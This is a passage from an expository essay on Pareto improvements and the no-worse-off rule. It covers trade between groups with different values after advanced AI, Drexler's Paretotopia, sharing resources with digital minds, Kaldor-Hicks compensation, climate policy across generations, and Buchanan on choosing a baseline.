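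*Stratified Utopia* extends this kind of division to many layers, with familiar human life near Earth and stranger projects further out. The essay puts the probability of something like this at about 5%. One reason for doubt is that people with modest wants may still compete for distant galaxies. They might want to be richer than their neighbours, or tell an AI system to make them as much money as possible. Locking in values early could help by stopping A from coming to want the galaxies it had agreed to give up, but only if A's values are modest when they are locked in.

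### When both groups want everything

In the galaxy example, the groups disagreed about which galaxies mattered most. Suppose instead that groups A and B each hold 50 of 100 identical units of resources. A gets 1 point from every unit that goes to A's favourite use and nothing from units that go to B's, and the reverse is true for B. These values are linear, since the hundredth unit adds as much as the first. Each group scores 50 by putting its own units to its favourite use. If A gives B a unit, A loses a point and B gains one, so no trade can make one group better off without making the other worse off.

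Two groups whose values stay fixed can still gain by trading if some joint use of their resources serves both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. In their example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Even an imperfect joint use can help. If a joint use is worth 70% of the best use to each group, devoting everything to it gives both 70 points instead of 50. When the shares are unequal, this can leave the larger group worse off. If A holds 90 units and B holds 10, devoting everything to the joint use would lower A from 90 points to 70. But each group could put in 10 units. The 20 shared units are then worth 14 points to each, so A scores 80 + 14 = 94 and B scores 14. Both gain 4 points.

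Both groups can gain from the joint use only if its value to A and its value to B, each as a fraction of that group's best use, add up to more than 1. With fractions of 0.7 each, moving one unit into the joint use takes 1 point from whoever supplied it and gives each group 0.7 points. The total gain is 1.4 points, so the groups can share the loss in a way that leaves both better off. If the fractions were 0.6 and 0.3, no division of the loss would leave both better off.

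Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will often meet this condition. Once technology lets people aim at exactly what they value, each view's best use of a galaxy may be very specific, and a compromise may be worth little to anybody. Views that look similar can be especially hard to combine. Two people who value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

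Groups with linear views can still trade if they value resources differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention groups that want habitable planets, groups that want resources soon and groups that are more willing to take risks. But the less the groups differ in these ways, the more they have to rely on using resources in ways that serve several groups at once.

Linear values might also become more common as people grow richer, even if nobody's underlying preferences change. Someone might want a comfortable life first and then as many galaxies as possible. While resources are scarce, another group can satisfy most of this person's wants by offering comfort. Once this person has all the comfort they can use, only galaxies will tempt them. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that the same bargaining procedure could give very different results depending on when people use it. Fixing everyone's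 preferences today would not remove this difference, because those preferences may already include the desire for galaxies.

### Which views would do well from trade?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade could lead to a "mostly-great" future when only a minority holds the correct moral view. Such a future would achieve most of the value that view says is possible, which is a more demanding standard than everyone gaining.

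Moorhouse and MacAskill's answer depends mainly on whether a view sets a limit on how good the future can be. If it does, and limited resources can get close to that limit, other groups can satisfy the view with a small share of resources. They recommend giving such views at least that share. If the view is linear, its supporters can achieve most of what they want only by controlling most of the resources or by finding a very good joint use. So if nobody carries out threats, they expect trade to fall short only on linear views. Threats would make the outlook worse for several other views, especially those that give bad things more weight than good ones.

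How well a linear view does then depends on how much its supporters control before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind, since such preferences are unusually common among altruists today. If resources are divided in those proportions and trade adds little, the altruists' view would get about 1% of what it could have had.

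Traders in this future would have some advantages that Victoria and Paul lack. Superintelligent AI could enforce contracts and search for deals at very little cost, which would solve most of the problem of factual trust. But a dictatorship might leave nobody with the right values to trade, and a majority could ban what a minority values most. In a summary on the EA Forum, MacAskill compares such bans to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on the best goods money can buy. He calls partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future. Even so, he expects that if humanity survives, the future will achieve only 5–10% of its possible value.

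A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asks why anyone should aim at a near-best future when trade will probably miss it too, and would prefer to look for reliable improvements on the present. This is a fair challenge to the series' priorities, but it is not an objection to trade. B has good reason to accept the deal that takes it from 10 to 14, even though the deal leaves it very far from its ideal.

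### Goods that everyone values a little

Moorhouse and MacAskill's pessimism about linear values applies best when there are only a few groups and they have nothing in common. If many people share even a weak interest in something, they can gain much more by trading. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) develops this point for moral public goods, which are things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, but that each person underfunds when acting alone.

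*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates the problem with a kingdom of rich nobles who care only slightly about the peasants. No noble thinks it worthwhile to give money away, but every noble may prefer a heavy tax on all nobles, since each pays only their own share and the peasants receive the total.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, or with flourishing civilisations that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and cares nothing for other people's simulations. If they act alone, everyone chooses simulations, and each person gets one galaxy that they value at 1. If they all switch to flourishing civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies that they value at a thousandth each, for a total of 1,000.

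The condition for a useful joint use explains why the gain is so large. With two groups, the fractions add up to at most 2, so groups with equal shares can at most double their scores. Here each person's fraction is only 0.001, but the fractions of a million people add up to 1,000.

In a second example from Forethought, a society of 10 billion people has $100 trillion to spend. Everyone wants basic comforts, which have quickly diminishing returns, and values both their own projects and a shared good linearly. Each person values a dollar spent on their own projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

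| Who controls the money | Basic comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The preferences are the same in all three rows. When people act together, each dollar someone gives up brings $10 billion to the shared good, enough to outweigh their strong preference for their own projects. A rule that fixed everyone's values would therefore leave the use of almost all the money undecided.

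The difficulty is that everyone would rather leave the contributing to others. In the example with a million galaxies, a person who keeps their own galaxy while the rest switch scores about 1,001 instead of 1,000. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, but a single refusal would block it. If the contract needs only 90% of them, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought modelled such a contract for 100 million people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.001% of a dollar spent on themselves. Each signatory would pay $1 and receive a benefit worth $900, but the chance of getting enough signatures was only 0.001%.

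People might change their own values to avoid paying for a shared good. If organisers ask only those who care about the good to contribute, someone could arrange to stop caring and let the others fund it. Value lock-in would prevent this once it was in place, but people who expected the lock-in could still change their values beforehand.

Forethought concludes that taxation is probably the best available method, but taxing people who don't value the shared good at all leaves them worse off by their own preferences, which violates the no-worse-off rule. Exempting them would satisfy the rule, but it would give everyone a reason to claim not to value the good. A society that insists on Pareto improvements may therefore have to give up a thousandfold gain for nearly everyone because it can't identify the few people who would lose.

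Forethought also discusses a way to fund the shared good without taxes or contracts. Some decision theorists hold that people should treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. In a large enough universe, someone who funded the good would have evidence that very many others were funding it too, and so would have little reason to free-ride. This only works for people who accept that theory and think that enough distant agents reason as they do.

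The gains also depend on how people divide their spending. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they keep doing so, making the shared good cheaper won't lead them to spend more on it. People may also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. A nationalist who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world would rather cooperate with 1 billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide.

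### Deals that depend on not knowing

Some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the chance to make them can pass. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) therefore disputes the common view that people should put off lasting agreements until they have learned and reflected much more.

The joint use worth 70% to each group shows how this could happen. Suppose A and B have linear values and equal chances of being the one that ends up controlling all 100 units. Each expects 50 points on average, so both would agree now to devote everything to the joint use and score 70 for certain. But once A knows it has won, it can get 100 points by itself and has no reason to accept 70. To get the benefit, the groups would have to bind themselves before they knew who had won, and perhaps before they had thought very hard about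 what they value.

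## How much welfare does the no-worse-off rule give up?

How much welfare the no-worse-off rule gives up depends mainly on whether the people who gain from a change can compensate those who lose. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cem, the rule gave up 8 of a possible 11 units when nobody could pass welfare to anyone else, but only 1 unit when they could. Some researchers argue that very fast growth would make compensation so easy that the rule would give up almost no welfare. Others have estimated how much every generation could gain at once from a climate policy.

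### A thousandfold increase in resources

The argument from growth underlies the term "Paretotopia", which came up in the exchange with Armstrong. In his 2018 talk, Drexler considered two parties who must divide a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, whatever one party gains, the other loses. He then considered a growing stock, assuming that each party's welfare rises with the logarithm of what it holds. Every doubling would then add the same amount of welfare, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 would add as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

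Drexler made his case with diagrams, but it can also be made with numbers. Suppose the total is 1 and each party starts with 0.5. The table shows how much welfare each party gains, in natural logarithms, if the total grows to 1.5 or to 1,000.

| New total | Division | First party's gain | Second party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 and 0.15 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
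| 1,000 | 500 and 500 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1,000 | 900 and 100 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

When the total grows by half and the first party takes 90% of it, the second party drops from 0.5 to 0.15. When the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the second party with 100, which is 200 times what it had. Keeping the second party at its starting level would take only 0.05% of the new total. The first party also has less reason to be greedy. Taking half already gives it a gain of 6.91, and taking 90% adds only about 0.59 to that. When the total is 1.5, the same increase more than doubles its gain.

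Drexler adds that grabbing is risky because it provokes a fight that an even division would avoid. He concludes that each party does best by aiming for a result that the others will see as reasonably fair. The strength of this point depends on what a party would lose by being defeated. Suppose a party can have half the total peacefully or fight for 90%, and defeat would destroy the growth and leave the party with its original 0.5. It should fight if its chance of winning is above 41% when the total is 1.5, or above 92% when the total is 1,000.

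But suppose the growth happens whoever wins, and the loser gets 10% of the total. The party should then fight if its chance of winning is above 73%, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Under logarithmic welfare, growth makes a fight less attractive only if the fight puts the growth at risk. Drexler has such fights in mind, since his example of a possible loss is global destruction. His argument is weaker when a party expects to win quickly and with little damage.

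### Drexler's own caveats

In a later essay with the same title as the talk, Drexler points out that a fixed logarithmic scale doesn't describe people very well. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a lot about getting $200,000 instead, but much less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. The formula treats the two differences as equal, so the extra 0.59 probably overstates how tempting greed is to people today.

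This helps his argument only while people judge the future from their present position. Once both parties hold 500, they may care about the next doubling as much as they once cared about the first. Drexler accepts that his argument needs, in effect, a single decision about a very large expansion, and that a series of small decisions would be different. At the historical growth rate he mentions, about 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase takes roughly 200 years. That is equivalent to about 17 successive increases of 50%, and in each one, a party that took 90% of the total would leave the other worse off. So the parties would need to agree on a division early, while nearly all of the growth was still ahead of them.

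Some people also want to have more than others, or to have power over them. Drexler thinks great wealth would somewhat ease the concern with status. In the talk he imagined billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people "only have orbital spacecraft". He thinks the desire for power is a harder problem, because it affects whether the weaker party is safe. A party with 900 units might use them to attack or dominate a party with 100, which would then be worse off than when both had 0.5. Drexler believes defensive technology could keep the weaker party secure despite this gap. He doesn't argue for this in detail, though he says it is central to whether Paretotopian outcomes are possible.

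His standard is also a little looser than the no-worse-off rule. In a Paretotopian outcome, (almost) everyone is better off than now and (almost) no one is worse off. He sets aside the deep disruption he expects from any great advance in technology, because he thinks it will come in every realistic scenario. Someone who would give up all the new wealth to keep their old way of life could therefore lose in a Paretotopia, and that loss would count under the strict rule.

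### How the cost falls as the total grows

Drexler's two parties start with equal shares, which hides most of the conflict between the two rules. With logarithmic welfare, a unit of resources does more good for whoever has less, so the welfare-maximising rule always divides the total equally. From equal shares, an equal division of a larger total makes both parties better off, so both rules permit it.

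Now suppose the richer party starts with 0.9 and the poorer with 0.1. The no-worse-off rule requires the richer party to keep at least 0.9. The table gives the largest gain in combined welfare that each rule allows.

| New total | Welfare-maximising rule | No-worse-off rule | Welfare given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no growth) | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.79 | 0.04 |
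| 1.8 or more | 2.20 or more | The same | 0 |

Without growth, the no-worse-off rule forbids any redistribution and gives up the whole welfare gain. Once the total has grown by half, the rule gives up about 2% of the gain. The loss disappears when half the new total equals what the richer party had at the start. In a real society, where the richest people own many thousands of times the average, reaching that point would take far more growth. But the loss would become small well before then, because keeping a few people at their old level takes a smaller share of the total as it grows.

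These figures assume that a society chooses the best change the rule permits, but the rule doesn't require it to. If the total held by Drexler's two equal parties grows to 1,000, one party could take 999.5 and leave the other with its original 0.5. This is still a Pareto improvement, but it raises combined welfare by 7.60, while an equal division raises it by 13.82. A society that only made sure nobody lost could therefore miss almost half of the available welfare gain, even with thousandfold growth, mostly because of how it divided the gains.

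### Sharing resources with digital minds

The argument from growth assumes that extra resources matter less and less to those who already have plenty, which might not be true of some beings. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising total welfare would then mean giving everything to the monster.

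Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious software could become something similar, a "super-beneficiary" that turns resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It could do without housing and medicine. Its designers could free it from the boredom that limits human pleasure, and it could copy itself in moments. They imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is worth as much to a digital mind as to a human, the energy does 120 times as much good when it goes to the digital minds.

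Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Under policy A, humans get all the resources.
- Under policy B, super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- Under policy C, super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They estimate that for a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, they think C may be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. They therefore suggest lowering the chances of both A and B to make C more likely, for reasons that include hedging against moral error and reflecting the balance of power between the parties.

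The utilitarian figure is simple arithmetic if wellbeing rises in proportion to resources. The human figure is harder to check. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they reached it. The post suggests they may think further resources do little for people who already have a very high standard of living. It also notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested in *Astronomical Waste* that an advanced society might invent new, resource-intensive ways for humans to live extremely well. Both claims were tentative, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

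We can test the estimate with Drexler's logarithmic formula by counting human welfare as zero at today's level of resources and comparing what humans gain under C and under A.

| Growth in total resources | Human gain under C, as a share of the gain under A |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | Negative: humans have a tenth of what they have now |
| 10,000-fold | 0% |
| A trillionfold (10¹²) | 67% |
| 10²⁰-fold | 80% |
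| 10⁴⁰-fold | 90% |

On this formula, resources would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ for 0.01% of them to give humans 90% of the possible gain. The estimate is therefore more plausible if people's wants can be fully satisfied, so that their welfare levels off faster than a logarithm does. This is probably true of many people, but not of those who want as many galaxies as they can get.

The no-worse-off rule needs much less than the 90% figure, because it requires only that humans do no worse than today. Under C, they reach that level once resources have grown 10,000-fold, if everyone gets at least what they had. By a total utilitarian's measure, the rule would then give up one ten-thousandth of the possible welfare. The absolute loss could still be enormous. If all the resources could support 10²⁰ happy digital lives, the human share could have supported 10¹⁶ of them.

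Shulman and Bostrom think that describing a good division is easier than keeping one side from trampling the other later, when digital minds may vastly outnumber humans. Suppose a government pays everyone the same basic income, including digital minds that can copy themselves. As their number grows, the payment shrinks until a human can't live on it, though a digital mind still can. If everyone also has one vote, the digital minds can then rewrite property rights.

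One of their proposals is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They also consider limits on copying, such as requiring anyone who makes a new mind to put up a bond large enough to meet its needs, or to share their voting power with their copies. Each of these measures restricts somebody's freedom or shapes their desires in advance. C therefore involves sacrifices beyond the 0.01% of resources, and the total sacrifice depends on whether the rule protects digital minds.

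### When the rule costs more

Compensation may be physically impossible. Broome and Foley (2015), in *A World Climate Bank*, illustrate this with two islands. Wind carries smog from Windward Island's factories to Leeward Island. If the Leeward Islanders can send payments, they can pay Windward to pollute less, and both islands gain. But if the wind is so strong that nothing can travel from Leeward to Windward, any cut in pollution leaves the Windward Islanders worse off, and nobody can compensate them. If the cut would lower Windward's welfare by 1 unit and raise Leeward's by 10, the no-worse-off rule forbids it and gives up a net gain of 9.

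In Broome and Foley's next version of the story, the Windward Islanders have been floating gifts downwind, and they can make up for the cut by keeping some of them. If they keep gifts worth 2 units to each island, Windward gains a net 1 unit and Leeward gains 8. The transfer works because Windward was already giving something it could withhold.

The no-worse-off rule gives up more welfare when someone would lose something that is hard to replace. Suppose a dam would benefit a city by 10 units but flood a valley where one family has always lived. If the family would accept a house elsewhere and some money, the city can pay and the rule gives up very little welfare. If no payment would make up for the valley, the rule forbids the dam and the city forgoes all 10 units. Growth doesn't necessarily help, because a richer city can offer the family more money but still can't replace the valley. Two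 groups that want the same site can sometimes take turns or draw lots, but sharing isn't possible here because the reservoir would cover the valley.

Status and other goods that depend on a person's position relative to others raise a similar problem. Suppose each of Drexler's parties cares about the logarithm of its own resources and also, with weight *β*, about the logarithm of the ratio between its resources and the other party's. If the total grows from 1 to 10 and the first party takes 90%, the second party has twice what it started with. But it now has a ninth of what the other has, and it is worse off overall if *β* is more than about 0.32. If the total grows to 1,000 instead, the same division leaves the second party worse off only if *β* is more than about 2.4.

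This supports Drexler's view that growth eases concerns about status without removing them. A person who cares only about being the richest gains nothing from growth and loses whenever somebody else overtakes them. If the no-worse-off rule counts being overtaken as a loss, it protects the present ranking as well as everyone's standard of living. A society then can't let the poor catch up unless it finds some other way to satisfy the person at the top.

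### Possible compensation and actual compensation

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that avoids these welfare losses. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if those who gain could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. Kaldor thought that whether they should pay was a political question, which economists had no special authority to answer.

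The move to M takes Ann, Ben and Cem from 5 each to 14, 9 and 3. It passes the test because Ann and Ben could give up enough of their gains to reach C, where all three are better off than they were at the start. But if Ann and Ben keep their gains, Cem stays at 3 and is worse off than before, even though they could have compensated him.

Hicks defended the test by arguing that the losses should even out over many changes. Suppose a society makes three changes like the move to M, and the gain of 9, the gain of 4 and the loss of 2 each go to a different person each time. By the end everyone has gained 11 units. This is a good argument if the losses fall more or less at random, but it fails if they keep falling on Cem, for example because he is poor or all the unwanted projects end up in his district. A society that had locked in its rules would also find it harder to correct such a pattern.

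Passing the Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't guarantee a rise in total welfare, because economists usually measure gains and losses in money. Suppose a change gives $1,000 to someone who has $1 million and takes $500 from someone who has $10,000. The change passes because the winner could compensate the loser. But if welfare is logarithmic in wealth, the loser's welfare falls by about 50 times as much as the winner's rises. The test can therefore conflict with the welfare-maximising rule as well as with the no-worse-off rule.

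The economist Tibor Scitovsky found another difficulty in 1941. A change can pass the test, and once it has happened, the reverse change can pass too. Suppose Dina and Emil, the only two people in a village, can plant their land in two ways. Dina gets 2 units of welfare from each basket of apples and 1 from each loaf of bread. Emil gets 1 from each basket and 2 from each loaf.

| Planting | Dina has | Emil has | Dina's welfare | Emil's welfare |
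|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 baskets, 3 loaves | 2 loaves | 7 | 4 |
| Orchard | 2 baskets | 3 baskets, 2 loaves | 4 | 7 |

Suppose the village starts with wheat. If it planted the orchard, Emil could give Dina two baskets of apples, which would leave her with 8 units and him with 5. Both would be better off than with wheat, so the orchard passes the test. But suppose the village plants the orchard and Emil keeps his apples. If the village went back to wheat, Dina could give Emil two loaves, which would leave her with 5 units and him with 8. Both would be better off than with the orchard, so the return to wheat also passes.

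Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. In this example neither change would qualify, so the village would get no advice. Actually paying compensation is a more useful way to end the back-and-forth. If the village plants the orchard and Emil hands over the two baskets, Dina has 8 and Emil has 5, and no division of the wheat harvest would leave both at least as well off. But if the village had started with the orchard and switched to wheat with compensation, Dina would have 5 and Emil would have 8. Both results satisfy the no-worse-off rule, so who does better depends on the starting point.

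### Cutting emissions without a sacrifice

Economists can compare the rules on a real problem, climate change. People who burn coal and oil pay for the fuel but not for the harm their emissions do to others, so they burn too much. Economists call this unpriced harm an externality. It normally makes the outcome inefficient, so a Pareto improvement is possible.

Broome and Foley argue that people living now could reduce emissions without making a sacrifice, even though later generations can't send anything back in time. They compare the present generation to the Windward Islanders who send gifts, because it leaves roads, cities and unused natural resources to its descendants. It can therefore spend less on roads and more on wind farms and insulation, while consuming as much as before. Later generations would inherit less ordinary capital but a cleaner atmosphere, and would be better off if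 the present generation got the balance right. Broome calls this approach "efficiency without sacrifice".

Broome and Foley also describe a way to pay people who wouldn't otherwise have left anything to their descendants. Suppose a young generation pays larger pensions to the old, and later receives larger pensions from people who are not yet born. The young generation breaks even over its lifetime, and money has in effect moved from the later generation to the earlier one.

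Within each generation, somebody would still have to compensate the people who lose from higher energy prices, including ordinary consumers and the owners of coal, oil and gas reserves. Broome and Foley would compensate the owners only for what the reserves are really worth. They think the market price is too high because it includes fuel that people could never burn without wrecking the economy that would have to pay for it. To raise the money, they propose a World Climate Bank that would sell bonds backed by taxes, including carbon taxes.

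The theory shows that such a deal exists but not how much it would be worth. Rezai, Foley and Taylor (2010), in *Global Warming and Economic Externalities*, estimate the gains with a model of the world economy over 600 years. In each decade, a single representative person stands for everyone alive and decides how much to consume, invest in ordinary capital and spend on reducing emissions. Carbon dioxide reduces output slightly at 380 parts per million, the model's starting concentration, and to zero at 780.

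In business as usual, each person correctly expects the climate to get worse but ignores the tiny effect of their own emissions. They invest heavily in ordinary capital and spend nothing on reducing emissions. Climate damage eventually reduces consumption per person to almost 20% below its starting level. If emitters pay the true cost of their emissions, the world spends about 1–2% of its output on reducing them, and consumption per person ends up more than four times as high as in business as usual.

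A comparison by Rezai and colleagues comes close to measuring how much welfare the no-worse-off rule gives up. In their standard version of the model, the best path has slightly lower consumption in the first decade than business as usual, because spending on emissions cuts brings such a high return that the representative person chooses to leave more to the future. When they solve the model again with a person who cares more about keeping consumption even over time, consumption is higher than under business as usual in every decade. This second path is not quite the best by the standard version's measure of welfare, but they consider the division of gains between generations minor compared with the gains themselves.

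Rezai and colleagues also explain why other economists have so often described cutting emissions as a sacrifice. Earlier studies, including those of William Nordhaus, compared the best policy with a path on which nobody spends money on reducing emissions but investors take the cost of emissions into account. People on that path build less capital and consume more in the early decades. Compared with them, people who follow the best policy seem to give something up for about 30 years. Rezai and colleagues argue that this path doesn't describe business as usual, where investors ignore the damage. A society that applied the no-worse-off rule could therefore permit or forbid the same policy, depending on which forecast it used as the baseline.

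The size of the gains depends on assumptions that favour early action. Rezai and colleagues put climate damage at the higher end of the usual range, and in their model emissions reduce output immediately. Much of the actual harm comes later, so early generations would get less of the benefit and rely more on transfers. The model also uses a single representative person, so it can't show which people lose. Rezai and colleagues accept that it can't answer who should compensate whom.

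Models with many overlapping generations can partly answer this question. In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021) built one with 55 periods, three fossil fuels that become more expensive to extract, and clean energy. They used Nordhaus's equations for carbon, temperature and damage, and looked for the carbon tax that would raise every current and future generation's welfare by the same percentage, and by as much as possible. With damage at the high end, that tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5% a year, reaching about $147 after 50 years. It raises every generation's welfare by almost 5%.

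Kotlikoff and colleagues warn that this takes major redistribution between generations. A tax on its own would impose costs now and deliver most of its benefits later, so later generations have to pay for part of the earlier ones' gain. The no-worse-off rule also doesn't require equal gains, since it allows some generations to break even. The 5% therefore shows what a society could achieve without making any generation worse off, but not how much more total welfare a policy with losers could produce.

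Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues give a later estimate by region in *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* They find that exactly equal gains would require exceptionally high payments from future generations in some regions. If no generation in any region has to pay more than 10% of its consumption, everyone can still gain at least 4%. But they find that the tax does far too little to limit climate change unless all the major emitters, above all China, adopt it immediately. One large country could therefore prevent most of the gain for everyone else by refusing.

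### What Broome thinks the approach leaves out

Broome and Foley accept the conclusion of Nordhaus and of the economist Nicholas Stern that the best response to climate change would require people now to consume somewhat less. Stern recommended giving up perhaps 2% of income for a much larger rise in world income 150 years later. Investment turns goods today into more goods later, so even someone who values equality between generations may want the present one to save more. Broome and Foley still favour a deal that benefits everyone, because decades of negotiations have shown that governments won't accept a sacrifice, and they think such a deal would buy off the opposition.

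They also insist that emitters have no right to this compensation. If someone harms a neighbour every day until the neighbour pays them to stop, the payment leaves both better off, but the harm was still unjust. Broome's *Efficiency and Future Generations* repeats that a Pareto improvement wouldn't correct the injustice of climate change and would do little to improve the world's very unequal distribution of wealth. He and Foley suggest giving most of the gains to poor people and to those who have emitted little, which the rule permits as long as the rich don't lose.

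The philosopher Rob Lawlor thinks the whole argument may be dangerous. He claims that it rests on assumptions open to challenge and could harm both present and future generations. For example, governments might cut ordinary investment, as the plan requires, but then fail to reduce emissions enough. Later generations would inherit less capital and a damaged climate. This risk is especially high when the present generation compensates itself in advance, because the people who would bear the loss are not yet alive to object.

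Broome has since written that common notions of efficiency break down when a policy changes who will exist (Broome 2024, *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, a list of his papers with short summaries). A century of different energy policy would change where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Many of the people who would live in the cleaner future wouldn't exist under business as usual, so it is unclear what it would mean for the policy to leave them no worse off. Broome offers a new notion of efficiency that preserves the main lessons of the theory, but he concedes that they then have less practical significance.

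## No worse off than what?

The no-worse-off rule needs a baseline, and a society has at least four to choose from:

- The present state is how well off each person is now.
- The expected future is how well off each person would be later if the society made no change.
- The no-agreement outcome is what each person would get if bargaining failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on contractarianism, treats some account of this position as a basic part of any social contract theory.
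- An equal division is what each person would get if everyone had the same share of resources.

A society could also hold a lottery to pick one person to decide. The table applies the four baselines to options P, M and C from the example of Ann, Ben and Cem.

| Baseline | Ann, Ben, Cem | P (7, 6, 5) | M (14, 9, 3) | C (11, 8, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 5, 5, 5 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
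| Expected future, if Cem's land is failing | 5, 5, 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Expected future, if everyone is getting richer | 8, 8, 8 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No-agreement outcome, if Ann can seize land | 9, 3, 1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Equal division | 5, 5, 5 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

If Cem's land is failing, M becomes a Pareto improvement, because it leaves him with 3 when he would otherwise have 2. A society that measured from the present would forbid M in order to protect him, and if the only alternative was to do nothing, he would end up one unit worse off than under M. If everyone is getting richer, P stops being a Pareto improvement, because all three would do better by waiting. A floor at today's level would then give them little protection.

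The expected future is therefore often the more sensible comparison, but it depends on a forecast. Ann and Ben, who gain most from M, have reason to predict that Cem's land will fail. Honest forecasters can disagree too, as Rezai and colleagues did with Nordhaus over what business as usual would look like.

Measuring from equal division gives the same results here as measuring from the present only because the three people start with equal shares. Suppose they now have 9, 4 and 2, and that equal shares would give them 5 each. Measuring from the present allows M and forbids P, because P takes 2 units from Ann. Measuring from equal division does the reverse. With equal division as the baseline, no one benefits from having started with more, but people who hold more than an equal share today could lose a great deal without counting as worse off. This baseline also needs a way to deal with people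 who need more than others, for example because of an illness.

### When the baseline moves

A society also has to decide whether the baseline moves. If it stays at (5, 5, 5), later decisions could take away everything people have gained since. If it moves up after each change, people keep their gains, but the final outcome can depend on the order of the changes.

Suppose the society discovers another option, D, which gives Ann 6, Ben 10 and Cem 10. From the present, it may move to either P or D. If it chooses P first, it can no longer move to D, because Ann would drop from 7 to 6. It can still move to C, and it ends there, at (11, 8, 6). If it chooses D first, it can't move to C, because Ben and Cem would lose, so it stays at (6, 10, 10). Cem ends with 6 or 10 depending on whether the society adopts P, a fairly small improvement, before it considers D. Ann therefore has a reason to propose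 P early.

Transfers don't help Cem much. Once the society has reached C, it could move to D and compensate Ann for her loss. But D contains only one more unit than C, so even if nothing were lost in the transfer, Cem could end up with at most 7. If the baseline were fixed at (5, 5, 5), the society could move from C to D without compensating anyone, but Ann would lose 5 units that she might have been counting on.

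The no-agreement outcome can also change without anyone choosing to change it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their essay for Forethought that the result of bargaining depends on each party's power and on what would happen without a deal, and that both can vary over time. A society that locks in a no-agreement baseline therefore preserves the balance of power that exists when it does so.

In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan explains how a shift in power can lead to a new agreement. In his example, anarchy would leave A with 10 units and B with 2, after subtracting what they use to attack each other and defend themselves. They agree to disarm, which gives A 15 and B 7. Later, A comes to think that a return to anarchy would leave them with 6 each. B would then lose only one unit if the agreement collapsed, while A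 would lose 9. A may therefore agree to a new division that gives A 13 and B 9, since 13 is 2 less than A has now but 7 more than A would have after a collapse.

A has a reason to make this concession only if the present rules might fail. Buchanan adds a third person and a state that enforces the agreement, and concludes that A won't give anything up while A trusts the state to enforce it. He also thinks a sufficiently determined government could maintain almost any set of rights. An institution that could enforce its rules for millions of years would remove A's reason to share.

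### Unjust starting points

Buchanan thinks reform has to begin with the status quo. "We start from here," he writes, because the rights people hold now are the only ones a state could enforce. He denies that this is a defence of those rights, and says almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement. But he asks who would impose a fairer one, and where they got the right. Even when the present distribution results from past wrongs, he thinks reformers should treat it as if people had agreed to it, since a forced correction would be a further violation.

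He therefore wants reformers to look for changes that everyone affected would accept, which often means paying the people who would lose. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), a discussion of his work, says that such a reformer must follow the compensation principle "through to its logical conclusion". It then asks what happens if the status quo already favours one group and the reform is meant to change that.

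Slavery is the hardest case for Buchanan's approach. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, examines Buchanan's account of slavery as something like a contract, in which a weaker person accepts enslavement to escape death. Buchanan meant to explain slavery, not to justify it, and he called it self-evidently unfair. He didn't discuss what his approach would require for abolition. But Meadowcroft argues that if slaveowners hold rights, and nobody may change rights without the holders' consent, slaveowners can veto abolition.

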